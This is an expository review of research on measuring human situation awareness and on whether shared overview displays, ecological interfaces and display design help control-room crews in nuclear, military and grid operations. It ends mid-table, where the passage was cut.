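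In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the experimenter asks questions one at a time while the work continues and the screens stay on, and records how long each answer takes. A specialist who hasn't memorised the line's load but knows where to find it will still answer quickly, and for a supervisor, knowing where to look may be just as useful as remembering the figure. But participants can put off a question until they are ready, so busy people tend to answer in their quieter moments, when their awareness may be better than usual.

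Self-ratings are cheaper. The most common one, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), asks people after a task how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had to give. It combines the answers into one score:

score = understanding + attention available − attention demanded

A person can score lower on this scale just by being busier. In *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior*, pilots with few flying hours rated themselves after simulated flights with and without a second task. The second task lowered their average score from 21.5 to 18.0. Their ratings of demand rose by 4.4 points, more than enough to account for the drop, and their ratings of their own understanding did not change significantly.

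Different methods of measuring situation awareness don't seem to measure the same thing. Salmon, in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, compared a freeze test, a self-rating and an interview about critical incidents on one military planning task. Scores from the three methods did not correlate significantly with each other, and only the freeze test scores correlated with how well people planned.

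Eye tracking has a different limit, since it records where people looked but not what they understood. As the life-support experiment showed, people can open the right readings without taking them in.

### How often the tests detect a difference

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, reviewed 243 studies and compared the sensitivity of the question-based tests. Sensitivity here means the share of studies in which a test detected a difference that the researchers expected, such as one between novices and experts or between two displays, and is unrelated to the d′ in the luggage experiments. SAGAT's sensitivity was 94% and SPAM's was 64%. SPAM also interfered with people's work in 40% of the studies that checked for interference.

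Moens and colleagues point out that the 94% covers only the 64 studies that used SAGAT as Endsley intended. Across all 152 SAGAT studies, the figure was 85.5%, still well above SPAM's. They recommend SAGAT as the best current practice but note that the evidence they found for its validity comes from Endsley's own reviews.

A high percentage is evidence for the test only if the expected differences were real. When a new display doesn't help anyone, a good test should find no difference, but this way of counting treats that result as a failure of the test. Even when a test detects real differences in awareness, those differences may have little effect on the work.

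### How strong is the link with performance?

Researchers usually express the link between situation awareness and performance as a correlation, r, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line. In Endsley's review, the average correlation was 0.46 when awareness was measured with SAGAT and 0.41 when it was measured with SPAM.

In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) went back to 38 of the 46 papers behind Endsley's figures and found 241 correlations, which averaged 0.29. Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so, leaving out about half.

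Averaging only the correlations that are significant or close to it guarantees a high average when studies are small. The median study had 24 participants, and with so few people a correlation must reach about 0.27 to come close to significance. A study that found correlations of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45 would enter the average as 0.45, although the mean of the three is 0.25.

Endsley also counted a study as evidence of a link if at least one of its correlations was significant. Bakdash and colleagues calculated how easily that happens. If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test with 24 people has a 41% chance of reaching significance. In a study with three such tests, the chance that at least one succeeds is

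1 − (1 − 0.41)³ = 0.79

Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, defend the concept of situation awareness partly because objective measures of it predicted performance in 89% of studies. But a moderate correlation would produce about the same percentage under this way of counting (88% with four tests).

Endsley left results out on the grounds that not every aspect of awareness matters to every aspect of performance. Endsley and Sasangohar make the same argument against Bakdash's work, which they say ignores the logical connections between awareness and performance. They have a point, because knowing the load on the northern line should help a specialist prevent an overload but won't help them write a clear shift report. Averaging the two correlations would understate how strongly knowing the load is related to preventing overloads.

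Statistical significance is a poor way to find the relevant pairs, however, because some irrelevant pairs are significant by chance and many relevant ones are not significant in small studies. Researchers could name the relevant pairs before the experiment and report all of them, whatever the result. Endsley and Sasangohar don't address this problem, and they cite the 0.46 again.

A larger meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021) pooled 678 correlations from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, and the plausible range for an individual result ran from −0.15 to 0.60. If awareness and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 means that about 58 of every 100 people with above-average awareness also perform above average. The number would be 50 with no correlation and 65 with Endsley's 0.46.

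Bakdash concludes that awareness predicts performance only weakly on average, and that training or equipment that improves awareness may not improve performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pooled 265 results from 87 studies, describes the link as moderate. These descriptions may refer to similar correlations, since researchers often call a correlation of 0.3 moderate.

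### What could hide or inflate the link

A measured correlation between situation awareness and performance can be lower than the true one because tests with a handful of questions are noisy. Moens and colleagues cite a study of nursing students in which SAGAT's reliability ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where 1 would mean no noise. If the reliability is 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.26 corresponds to a correlation of 0.26 ÷ √0.5, or about 0.37, between performance and what people actually knew.

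The relationship may also be curved. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, had 39 fighter pilots fly simulated battles in groups of four. In the debriefing, an interviewer asked what each pilot had known at critical moments and compared the answers with a reconstruction of the flight. Groups with more accurate knowledge did better on some measures of losses and kills, but each further gain in accuracy helped less. An ordinary correlation measures how closely data fit a straight line, so it understates a relationship like this. Similarly, a redispatch specialist gains much from learning that a line will overload around five o'clock, but almost nothing more from learning that it will happen at 5:04.

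Even 0.29 may be too high an estimate of the link, because Bakdash and colleagues found another 139 correlations that researchers had tested but not reported in detail.

Workload alone could also produce a correlation between awareness and performance. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose in a task with unmanned vehicles. If a heavy workload also makes people perform worse, awareness and performance will fall together even if neither affects the other. An organisation that buys a new display because it raises awareness scores should therefore also test whether it helps operators catch more faults or catch them sooner.

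### Explaining an accident by "lost" awareness

*Situation Awareness and Team Performance* cites a review by Hartel, Smith and Prince of more than 200 aviation mishaps, which found that a lack of situation awareness was the leading cause. Whether that finding explains anything depends on how the investigators knew that awareness was lacking. Suppose an aircraft flies into a mountain, and an investigator infers that the crew had lost situation awareness because they would otherwise have turned. Giving lost awareness as the cause of the crash would then be circular. Dekker and Hollnagel criticised situation awareness on much the same grounds as they criticised complacency.

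Researchers can answer the charge that situation awareness is only another name for good performance by measuring awareness independently. They need to choose the questions in advance, collect the answers before anyone knows the outcome, and test people who succeed as well as people who fail. A freeze test in a simulator can meet all these conditions. The modest correlations between awareness and performance also offer some reassurance, because they would be close to 1 if the two were the same thing.

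Awareness ratings collected after the task don't meet the conditions, because people who know they did well tend to rate their awareness more highly. Bakdash and colleagues say researchers occasionally use task performance itself as the measure of awareness, and those studies don't meet the conditions either.

Accident investigators can't freeze the event and ask questions, but they can sometimes establish what a person knew. The controller at Überlingen did not know that TCAS had told the Tupolev's crew to climb. A recording of the crew reporting the command in time would have refuted that specific claim. Saying that the controller had "lost situation awareness" would add no information. Even when the evidence shows that someone lacked a piece of knowledge, investigators who study only accidents can't tell whether that gap is a common cause, because they don't know how often other people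 had the same gap and nothing went wrong.

### Does a team need the same picture?

Endsley locates awareness in each person's head. A team has good awareness if every member knows what their own job requires, and shared awareness is the overlap. Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and others locate awareness in the whole system of people and tools. On this distributed account, a specialist, a switching list and a piece of software may each hold part of the information the team needs. These parts don't have to match, as long as they fit together and reach whoever needs them.

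Endsley doesn't think everyone needs to know everything, so the two accounts agree on much of what a crew needs. They differ over facts that matter to several people. Suppose the specialist at the switching desk on the Swiss shift learns that the line next to the northern line will stay out of service three hours longer than planned. This affects all three specialists, and the two accounts lead to different displays.

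| | Shared account | Distributed account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching specialist sees | The outage and its new end time, on a display all three can see | The revised switching order and the repair crew's status |
| Redispatch specialist sees | The same display | How much power the northern line can still take |
| Balancing specialist sees | The same display | Which power plants can't deliver their full reserve |
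| How to test it | Ask all three when the line will return | Trace whether each desk received what it needed in time |

With the shared display, the redispatch specialist doesn't have to ask a colleague when the line will return to service. If an overload leaves 300 seconds to act and the other steps take 290, a 20-second question would make the order late. But each specialist has to work out what the outage means for their own desk and ignore facts that matter only to the others.

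The distributed design does that for them, but only if every connection works. If the software fails to update the balancing desk, the specialist there will keep counting on reserves that aren't available, and the other two specialists may have no reason to notice.

The distributed account is also harder to test. Moens and colleagues found few tools that measure the awareness of a whole system, and researchers have mostly built models of it, such as maps of which person or device holds which piece of knowledge. The distributed account is useful after an accident because it directs investigators to how information travelled instead of to the person who lacked it.

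### When two people agree and are both wrong

*Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams* (Saner, Bolstad and colleagues, 2009) studied 17 trainees practising military rescues. They worked in four separate teams and exchanged information by e-mail, chat, fax and a shared bulletin board. The researchers stopped each of five scenarios three times and asked everyone how many incidents were under way and what was happening in each.

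When two people answer the same question, both may be right, or only one may be. If both are wrong, they may give the same answer or different ones. Saner and colleagues illustrate this with two people who should know seven facts. The first reports five of them and adds two false ones. The second reports four and adds one of the first person's false ones. They agree on four things, only three of which are true, and one of the seven facts is unknown to both.

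The researchers therefore penalised trainees for reporting the wrong number of incidents. If a trainee reported four when there had been three, the researchers multiplied their score on the other questions by 0.67. After the researchers applied this penalty and excluded the question about the number of incidents from the average, individual scores fell from 0.27 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and shared awareness scores fell from 0.60 to 0.40.

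Those two corrected figures can't both measure correct knowledge, because two people can't have more correct knowledge in common than they have individually. The shared score comes from a formula that compares how well two people did:

similarity = 1 − |first score − second score| ÷ (first score + second score)

If two trainees each get 20% of a question right, their similarity score is 1, the maximum, even if they got different parts right. Saner and colleagues acknowledge that the formula measures how close two people are in their general level of awareness. Counting the answers that both people got right would be simpler and stricter.

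One of the four teams was supposed to gather information from the others and pass it on. The study's other main result was that shared awareness was lowest overall among pairs with close links to this team. Because of the team's role, the researchers had expected it to be highest there, and the first three scenarios did show that pattern. The result is less certain than it looks, because the analysis treated 136 pairs as separate cases when they all came from the same 17 people.

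Crew members who all get their information from one display are especially likely to make the same mistake. If a faulty sensor shows the northern line at 60% of its capacity when it is at 90%, all three Swiss specialists may agree on 60% and see no reason to check. They would get full marks on a test that scored only their agreement. In a simulator, the experimenter can compare their answers with the true load. In a real control room, the specialists are more likely to notice the error if one of them still gets the reading from a different source.

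## Do shared displays help a team understand what is happening?

In older nuclear control rooms, indicators and controls covered the walls, so the whole crew could see the state of the plant at any time and notice when a colleague walked to a panel and turned a knob. After computers replaced the panels, operators moved to individual workstations that show only a small part of the plant at a time, and operators sitting next to each other may not know what the other is doing.

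Engineers introduced shared displays, which several people can see at once, to restore some of what the wall panels had provided. *Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators' Performance in the Context of Overview Displays* (Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald, 2024) explains that researchers feared crew members would communicate less well and lose situation awareness if they couldn't see each other's work. The proposed remedy was a large overview screen at the front of the room.

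### What a shared display is supposed to do

*Group-View Displays for Enhancing Crew Performance* drew on research into teamwork and computer design to describe how shared displays could support a crew. At the time, designers had guidelines for how a shared display should look but little guidance on what it should do. The table gives the main benefits people expect, with examples from the Swiss night shift.

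| Expected benefit | On the Swiss shift |
| --- | --- |
| Overview | All three specialists can see that the northern line is at 90% of its capacity |
| Common reference | One specialist points at a line, and the others know which one they mean |
| Awareness of colleagues' actions | The display shows that the switching desk has begun to put the neighbouring line back into service |
| Coordination | The redispatch specialist holds back an order that the returning line will make unnecessary |

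An experiment with people working alone can test whether a display gives a good overview, but testing whether it helps people coordinate requires a team.

Braseth and Fernandes (2024), in *Overview Displays for Nuclear Control Rooms*, introduced eight crews (28 operators in total) to one of two large displays, then interviewed them to collect good practices. Such interviews can reveal what a crew would use a display for, but finding out whether the crew would catch more faults with it requires a test.

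### Pairs defending an air base

Bolstad and Endsley (1998), in *Information Dissonance, Shared Mental Models and Shared Displays*, tested 16 pairs of people in a simulated air-defence game. In each pair, an air commander watched a radar screen showing unidentified aircraft approaching a base and decided which to shoot down. An intelligence officer read three unreliable sensors and told the commander what each aircraft was. Pairs earned points for destroying enemy aircraft and received penalty points for letting them through.

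Each pair played half the game with their monitors side by side, so they could see each other's screens, and half with a barrier between them. Half of the pairs also read each other's job descriptions beforehand and planned a strategy together. This was meant to give them a similar understanding of how the joint task works, called a shared mental model.

Pairs who had prepared in this way, with a little reading and a conversation, averaged 149.5 penalty points per ten-minute block, nearly a third fewer than the other pairs' 217.7. The experiment can't separate the effect of the reading from that of the conversation, because the other pairs did neither.

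The effect of the shared displays was less clear. Intelligence officers identified aircraft more slowly when they could see the commander's screen, which left the commander less time to act. Yet pairs who started with shared displays collected fewer penalty points than pairs who started without them, whose average of 244 points per block was the worst result in the experiment.

Officers were fastest when they worked without the shared displays after having used them. Bolstad and Endsley infer that seeing a partner's screen taught people the partner's job, and that they remembered it once the screen was gone. Practice may account for some of the speed, since these trials always came in the second half. If the inference is right, though, crews may benefit most from seeing each other's screens during training, before they have to work fast.

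High scores did not always reflect good teamwork. In five of the six best pairs, the officer identified every aircraft as soon as it appeared and largely ignored the commander's requests. This worked because there were never more than six aircraft on the screen.

#### Showing less

*The Effects of Task Load and Shared Displays on Team Situation Awareness* (Bolstad and Endsley, 1999) then tested whether people would do better if they saw only the parts of a partner's screen that they needed. Six pairs had no shared display, six could see the partner's whole screen, and six had an "abstracted" display. The abstracted display added the sensor readings to the commander's screen and gave the officer a list of aircraft ordered by distance from the base, along with each sensor's current reliability. The partners in every pair could talk to each other, and they played with up to three, six or nine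 aircraft at a time.

With three aircraft, the type of display made no significant difference to the scores. Between six and nine aircraft, rewards stopped rising for pairs who could see each other's whole screens but kept rising for the other pairs. The pairs who could see whole screens also had the most penalty points at nine aircraft.

Overall, pairs with the abstracted display scored significantly better than pairs with the full view, but not significantly better than pairs with no shared display. They earned about the same rewards as pairs with no shared display and received slightly fewer penalties, though the difference in penalties was not significant. Bolstad and Endsley nevertheless conclude that well-designed shared displays can greatly improve team performance. I think their results mainly support a warning that a shared display with too much on it can be worse than none when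 people are busy.

Even that warning rests on limited evidence. The full view was on a neighbouring monitor, while the abstracted information was on the person's own screen, so the harm may have come from having to look away rather than from the amount of information. The analysis also treated 162 trials as independent results, although only six pairs used each type of display. If trials by the same pair have a correlation of 0.5, a pair's nine trials provide only as much information about the display as 1.8 independent trials. One or two weak pairs could then have produced much of the difference.

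The pairs with the full view cooperated most by one measure. More than half of the aircraft their officers identified were ones the commander had requested, compared with fewer than a fifth in the other two groups. Yet these pairs had the worst scores, so a display can make people more responsive to each other without making the team more successful.

### When a shared picture takes the place of talk

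A shared display may add little when people can already share information by talking to each other. Perla, Markowitz and colleagues (2000), in *Gaming and Shared Situation Awareness*, tested communication and shared displays together in an online game called SCUDHunt. Six teams of four searched a grid of 25 squares for three hidden missile launchers. Each player controlled different sensors and saw only the results from those. After every turn, each player named the squares they thought contained launchers.

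The teams played under six conditions. They had voice communication, text chat or no communication, and in each case they played once with a map of everyone's search results and once without it. The researchers measured how far the players agreed:

agreement = total squares named ÷ number of different squares named

If four players each name three squares, they give 12 answers in total. If they all name the same three squares, the score is 12 ÷ 3 = 4, the maximum. If they name 12 different squares, the score is 12 ÷ 12 = 1.

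Perla and colleagues found that both communication and the shared map significantly increased agreement. They give the score for each game, from which one can calculate the average for each condition:

| | Without shared map | With shared map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No communication | 1.36 | 2.43 |
| Text chat | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| Voice | 2.40 | 2.59 |

The map helped a lot when players couldn't communicate. When they could, it raised agreement by only 0.16 on average, with a standard error of about 0.2, so chance could easily explain the gain. People in a control room can usually talk to each other, so the last two rows are more relevant to them.

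The map didn't show which sensor had produced each result, although some sensors were more reliable than others. Observers thought that teams with a regular search routine did better when they had the map but couldn't communicate, because they could guess who had searched where. This fits the idea that people get more from a shared display if they already know how their colleagues work.

The game can't show whether the shared map made teams more accurate. Four players who all chose the same three empty squares would get the maximum score for agreement. Perla and colleagues recorded where the launchers were but did not analyse how agreement related to accuracy. They suggest that one forceful player could lead a whole team to the wrong squares.

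The SCUDHunt players also had as much time as they wanted, so the time they spent talking mattered little. Talking is more of a burden when something goes wrong and the team has to act quickly. In another experiment, pairs ran a simulated process plant with or without shared displays. The shared displays helped more when unexpected faults arose, apparently because partners needed to ask each other fewer questions about the situation and negotiate less about what to do.

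#### Showing who is doing what

A display can also save people from reporting what they are doing. Gao, Cummings and Solovey, in *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, studied teams of three who controlled simulated unmanned vehicles. When an unknown contact appeared on a map, someone had to send a scout to identify it, and then someone had to send a vehicle to deliver aid to it or neutralise it.

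In their first experiment, the researchers compared teams whose members had specialised roles with teams in which anyone could do any task. Members of teams without specialised roles often sent vehicles to the same contact. In one session, an operator sent vehicles to four contacts that colleagues had already taken, while nobody dealt with another contact.

The second experiment tested ways to prevent this. It used 24 teams of students in which any member could do any task. One version of the interface turned contacts white and shrank them once someone had taken them. Another listed the contacts that nobody had taken, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Each team used all four versions.

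| Interface | Average seconds to finish with a contact | Chat messages per session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither tool | 292 | 13.8 |
| Marked contacts | 277 | 5.8 |
| List of untaken contacts | 262 | 5.2 |
| Both tools | 242 | 5.0 |

With both tools, teams finished with contacts 17% sooner and sent far fewer messages. They also rated their workload slightly lower, at 45.9 out of 100 instead of 49.8.

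Preventing duplicated work probably doesn't explain all the improvement. Marking the contacts greatly reduced duplication and the list hardly did, yet teams were faster on average with the list alone than with the marks alone. Gao and colleagues don't report whether that difference in speed was significant. Participants said the list was most useful for spotting new contacts and checking whether the team had forgotten any, which may also have saved time.

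This is good evidence for showing people what their colleagues are doing, but it isn't evidence for a large wall screen, because each participant saw the tools on their own screen and could not see anyone else's.

The benefit may also be smaller in a control room with fixed roles. Two specialists on the Swiss shift are unlikely to start the same task, because one handles switching and the other handles redispatch. In the first experiment, members of specialised teams never tried to do the same task on a contact at the same time, while members of the other teams did so an average of 3.4 times per session. A specialist on the Swiss shift would probably gain more from seeing how a colleague's work affects their own than which tasks the colleague has taken.

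### Licensed operators in nuclear simulators

Tests with nuclear operators give less support for shared displays. According to Fernandes and colleagues, the results in *Efficacy of Group-View Displays in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Kortschot, Jamieson and Wheeler, 2018) suggest that large overview displays may not have the expected effects on situation awareness, communication or diagnosis. Kortschot and colleagues argued that a display's content and design matter more than its physical arrangement.

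Fernandes, Braseth and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effects of Large Screen Overview Displays*, asked licensed operators about the state of a simulated plant. The operators worked alone or in a team and used either the large screen or their workstation displays. They were more accurate with the workstation displays but tended to answer faster with the large screen. The 2024 paper's description of this work mentions only the faster answers, which makes the large screen look better than it was.

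Teams were faster and more accurate than individuals, so working together had a more consistent benefit than either type of display. Operators in the experiment used the large screen in place of their workstation displays, whereas a real control room would normally provide both.

#### Matching and mismatched displays

The 2024 paper covers two experiments in which a total of 25 licensed operators answered questions about a simulated plant, such as how much auxiliary feedwater was flowing. They used the workstation displays, the large overview display, or both.

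In the first experiment, the overview had the same visual style as the workstation displays. In the second, it was a prototype for a different control room. The prototype divided the plant among eight tiles and used a different colour code.

| | Matching overview | Mismatched overview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operators | 12 | 13 |
| Correct answers, all conditions | 90% | 86% |
| Seconds per answer, all conditions | 9.0 | 15.2 |

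When the overview matched, operators did about equally well whichever displays they had. When it didn't match, they were least accurate but fastest with both displays on, though neither difference was statistically significant.

Fernandes and colleagues argue that the match between the displays was crucial, and recommend a consistent design. But the two groups of operators had different backgrounds. Everyone in the first experiment was used to pressurised water reactors, the type in the simulator, while some in the second came from plants with boiling water reactors. Those operators took twice as long per answer as the others in that experiment, a difference of about 10 seconds.

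The others must therefore have taken about 10 seconds per answer, close to the 9 seconds in the first experiment, so the operators' backgrounds can explain most of the gap in speed between the two experiments. Operators in the second experiment were slowest when they used only the workstation displays, and the mismatch can't explain this because the mismatched overview was turned off. Using the same colours throughout a control room is still sensible, but these results add little to the case for it.

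The experiments also left out much of what makes an overview useful. Each operator answered alone, so nobody had to coordinate with a colleague. Fernandes and colleagues cite Hildebrandt's suggestion that an overview may help by saving people from searching for the right page. The experiments couldn't measure that advantage because the researchers had already opened the necessary pages on the workstations and told operators not to change them.

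*Full Scale Evaluation of How Task-Based Overview Displays Impact Operator Workload* (Spielman, Hill and colleagues, 2016) describes a more realistic test. Crews handled simulated emergencies, including a loss of reactor coolant, with and without overview displays that showed information relevant to the emergency. The seven participants, all former Navy nuclear operators, rated their own situation awareness and workload after each scenario.

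Seven people can form only two or three crews, which is too few for a reliable comparison. The operators also knew whether they had the new displays, so their ratings may partly have reflected their opinions of the displays.

### How a shared display can do harm

Shared displays can divide attention, and this is the harm with the most experimental support. In the 1999 air-defence experiment, officers identified aircraft more slowly with either type of shared display, mainly when there were only three aircraft. They seem to have looked at the extra information when they had time to spare, and their scores were no worse. The full view of the partner's screen became a problem when the number of aircraft rose. A crew could therefore find a display helpful on quiet shifts and learn only in an emergency that it interferes with their work.

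Taking longer doesn't always mean that people are distracted. Commanders with the abstracted display took the longest to attack, but their pairs did at least as well as pairs without a shared display. Bolstad and Endsley think these commanders were using the extra information, while many commanders with the full view had too much to do and ignored theirs.

There is also good evidence that shared displays can reduce talk. In the 1999 experiment, commanders passed less information to officers when the pair had either type of shared display. The unmanned-vehicle teams sent less than half as many messages when they had either of the new tools.

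Talking less may be harmless when a shared display already shows what people would have said, but a bad sign when a team has no other way to share information. Most of the messages that the unmanned-vehicle teams stopped sending were about what someone was doing or planned to do. The interface now showed much of this, and the teams worked faster. In the earlier experiment without the tools, teams that sent fewer messages tended to leave contacts waiting longer before anyone took them (a correlation of −0.43).

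Conversation can also expose a misunderstanding that a display may not. Suppose the redispatch specialist on the Swiss shift asks whether the neighbouring line will still return at three o'clock. The switching specialist learns from the question that a colleague hasn't heard about the delay, and can correct them. If the redispatch specialist misreads the time on a shared display instead, nobody else may notice. Crews may lose some of these corrections when they talk less, but none of these experiments tested this.

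The third possible harm is that everyone relies on the same wrong information. Suppose each of the three Swiss specialists reads the load on the northern line from a different sensor, and each sensor is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. All three specialists will be wrong together about once in a million readings. If they instead read the load from a shared display that uses one sensor, they will all be wrong once in a hundred readings.

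With three separate sensors, at least one will be wrong about 3% of the time, and the crew may not have time to work out which. A shared display can avoid part of this problem by comparing several sensors and showing when their readings differ.

The calculation doesn't show how often crews would miss a false reading on a shared display. In *An explorative study of nuclear operators' perception of groupthink*, Kaarstad, McDonald and Odéen asked operators about the causes and consequences of groupthink, in which a group settles on a view without questioning it enough. The operators' experience can suggest when crews might be at risk, but it can't show whether a shared display makes groupthink more likely.

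Shared displays may affect how people use unreliable information. In the 1999 air-defence experiment, when the sensors disagreed, officers with either shared display were more inclined to accept what most sensors indicated, while officers without one relied more on the most reliable sensor. This is surprising, because both shared displays let officers check the sensors' reliability without asking the commander. Following the majority can be sensible, since two weaker sensors that agree may be better evidence than one stronger sensor. Bolstad and Endsley don't report whether the change made officers more or less accurate.

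Researchers could test this more directly by giving licensed crews a shared display that occasionally showed a false reading while their workstation displays showed the correct one. They could count how often the crews noticed the false reading and how often they acted on it. They would also need to test the same crews in emergencies where the shared display was correct, to find out whether the time it saved was worth the errors it caused.

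## What should a control room's displays, alarms and layout provide?

What a display shows seems to matter more than how many people can see it. Suppose a tank in a power plant holds 100 cubic metres of water when full. Its level should be about 70%, and an alarm sounds if it drops below 40% or rises above 90%. For the past ten minutes the level has fallen by one percentage point a minute, so it is now 60%. Meters show 5 cubic metres of water a minute entering the tank and 5 leaving it. A designer could show the operator any of the following:

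| Display | What a hurried operator sees | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bare number | 60% | Whether 60% is normal |
| A number with its normal range | 60%, between limits of 40% and 90% | That the level is falling |
| A trend | A steady fall from 70% to 60% | Why it is falling |
| Inflow, outflow and level together | Equal flows in and out, yet a falling level | Whether the tank leaks or a meter is wrong |

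The number with its range may be the most misleading of the four, because 60% is well inside the limits. The trend shows that the alarm will sound in about 20 minutes. The last display also gives a clue to the cause, because the readings should obey a simple rule:

change in volume = inflow − outflow

When inflow and outflow are equal, the level should stay constant. Since the tank is losing a cubic metre a minute, either water is escaping somewhere or an instrument is faulty. If the inflow were 4 cubic metres a minute, the level trend would look the same, but the readings would agree with each other and the operator would check the supply pump instead.

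An operator could do this subtraction with three separate numbers, but only after thinking of it and finding the right screens.

### Drawing the relationships

In ecological interface design, designers work out what the plant is for and which physical laws govern it, then draw the resulting relationships so that operators can see when something breaks them. The OECD Halden Reactor Project's *Installation of Halden Reactor Project Digital Interface Prototypes* (2013) gives an example from a research simulator in Norway, where the display of a reactor's condenser and feedwater system includes mass balances, temperature profiles and pump curves.

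Designers conventionally list the events they expect and provide the information each one requires. A mass balance still holds no matter what has gone wrong, so displaying it should also help operators with faults that nobody foresaw. Bainbridge thought designers tend to leave such faults to operators.

*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports a test of ecological displays at Halden with six licensed crews. The displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the researchers scored only the turbine operators. Each operator worked through six scenarios: two with ecological displays, two with computerised copies of the old wall panels, and two with an improved version of those copies that had small trend graphs. Procedures covered the faults in only half the scenarios. An expert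 awarded points for doing what specialists had agreed in advance was best.

The ecological displays had a clear advantage only in the five to ten minutes before the first alarm, in scenarios that the procedures did not cover. Lau and colleagues had expected them to help operators solve unfamiliar problems too, but the displays made little difference in the 30 to 40 minutes after the alarm. The tank example helps explain this pattern, because a mass balance can reveal a leak while the level is still at 60%, but once the alarm sounds, every operator knows that something is wrong.

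Each average in this comparison comes from just six runs, one per crew. The researchers adjusted the scores for how difficult operators found the work. Both newer displays seemed to make the work easier, so the adjustment may have removed or distorted part of their effect. The result is promising but needs repeating with more crews.

### Fitting more on the screen

Information Rich Design, also from Halden, tries to show a whole plant on one large screen and keep it readable. Alf Ove Braseth, one of its developers, explains in Nuclear Engineering International that every pressure, flow, level and temperature appears on the same kind of small trend graph. Designers adjust the scales so that normal values line up in a horizontal band across the screen. An operator can then spot a deviation as a break in the pattern, without reading numbers.

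The adjustment distorts the readings. If the designer puts the tank's target of 70% in the middle of the graph and its two alarm limits at equal distances above and below, a fall to 60% moves the line a third of the way to the lower limit, but a rise to 80% moves it halfway to the upper one. The pattern may also disappear during start-up, shutdown or a major upset, when few values are normal. Braseth therefore recommends these graphs for noticing deviations and the workstation displays for exact readings.

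The period a trend display covers is another compromise, because pressures can change within seconds, while levels take minutes and temperatures take longer still. Braseth found that ten minutes suits most variables reasonably well, but some screens also need trends that cover several hours.

The Halden designers reserve bright colours for warnings and draw pipes and other fixed features in faded grey. Because flashing alarms become tiring on a very large screen, they use a gentler animation instead.

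The complete design is supported more by reasoning than by evidence. Operators in the control room of Halden's research reactor rated one such screen highly for usability. Braseth and Fernandes summarise two later studies of an overview display in that room. In the first, the display improved crews' performance and situation awareness, lowered their workload, and narrowed the gap between the better and worse crews. In the second, crews performed acceptably with or without it, and it had no clear effect on workload or communication.

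### Choosing between overviews

Comparing overview displays with each other is a better test of design than comparing one with no overview. Vargas (2015), in *Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-based Design*, compared three prototypes from different design teams. In the study, 48 experienced control room operators watched for deviations in a simulated oil-refining process while also doing a second monitoring task.

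| Prototype | How it showed a deviation | Main results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calm Water | A coloured tag appeared above or below a centre line, further away for a larger deviation | Most accurate detection, and the operators' general favourite |
| Heat Map | Coloured cells showed present and past states | The least liked |
| Visual Thesaurus | Outlines changed colour around shapes that stood for types of gauge | Slowest responses and highest workload, but some benefit for awareness |

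The Calm Water prototype showed no tag for a normal reading, so anything that appeared deserved attention. Its success supports keeping normal readings inconspicuous, although the three prototypes differed in too many ways to credit any one feature. But on a display like this, a dead sensor can look just like a normal reading unless the designer gives lost signals their own mark.

The benefit of Visual Thesaurus for awareness is harder to interpret. Its users understood the plant better in their second trial than in their first, but this may only mean that they needed time to learn to use it.

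A test by the manufacturers Westinghouse and Mitsubishi gives stronger support for organising an overview by function. In *Enhanced Operator Support through Integrated Resources and Large Wall Panel Display Application*, Thomas, Sugibayashi and colleagues had 12 current or former licensed operators handle simulated accidents in pairs. One overview mainly showed numbers on a diagram of the plant, while the other grouped information by what each part of the plant does and included trends and alarms.

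With the functional overview, crews did 24% better at identifying important events and 27% better at diagnosing faults. Their supervisors opened half as many detailed screens. Crews did equally well whether the overview was on the wall or on their desks, so its content seems to have mattered more than its size. But the companies were testing their own product, and the test can't separate the effect of the grouping from the effect of the trends and alarms.

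#### What operators ask for

The 28 operators interviewed by Braseth and Fernandes wanted the overview display to be a stable reference they could read without opening menus. They would use their workstations for details and controlling the plant. They asked for key readings such as reactor power and pressure, the first alarm in any sequence, and trends or a countdown to help them see what was coming. Some worried about too much information, while others thought more was better. They also complained that the text was too small and the alarms did not stand out enough.

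These comments are useful, especially those about legibility, which a designer can easily misjudge. But only one of the eight crews had used such displays before, and operators don't always perform best with the displays they prefer.

In 2017, Idaho National Laboratory had one crew of three start up a simulated turbine with three different control setups. TheTASK took 42 minutes 49 seconds with the existing analogue controls, 38 minutes 24 seconds with digital controls, and 34 minutes 44 seconds with digital controls and an overview display. The crew still preferred the analogue controls, perhaps because they were used to them, and reported no significant difference in situation awareness between the setups.

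The overview appears to have saved 3 minutes 40 seconds, but the crew may have become faster with practice, since the researchers could not vary the order in which it used the equipment. The laboratory argues that the operators already knew the procedure too well to improve much. But they did not know the digital controls well and used them twice, so they may have become faster with those. With one crew and one run for each set of equipment, the study can't show how much the time would have varied without a change of equipment.

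Eye tracking showed that, with the overview display, the turbine operator looked at a wider range of instruments and spent less time looking at the alarm boards. This could mean better monitoring, or it could delay the operator's response to an alarm elsewhere in the plant. Because the start-up had no faults, we can't tell which from these results.

### What the standards recommend

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews control-room displays and controls using the guidance in NUREG-0700. ISO 11064 is an international standard for designing control centres. Braseth and Fernandes summarise what each recommends for overview displays, and report that the operators' wishes agreed with both. The experiments support some of this advice better than the rest.

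| Advice | Source | Support from tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
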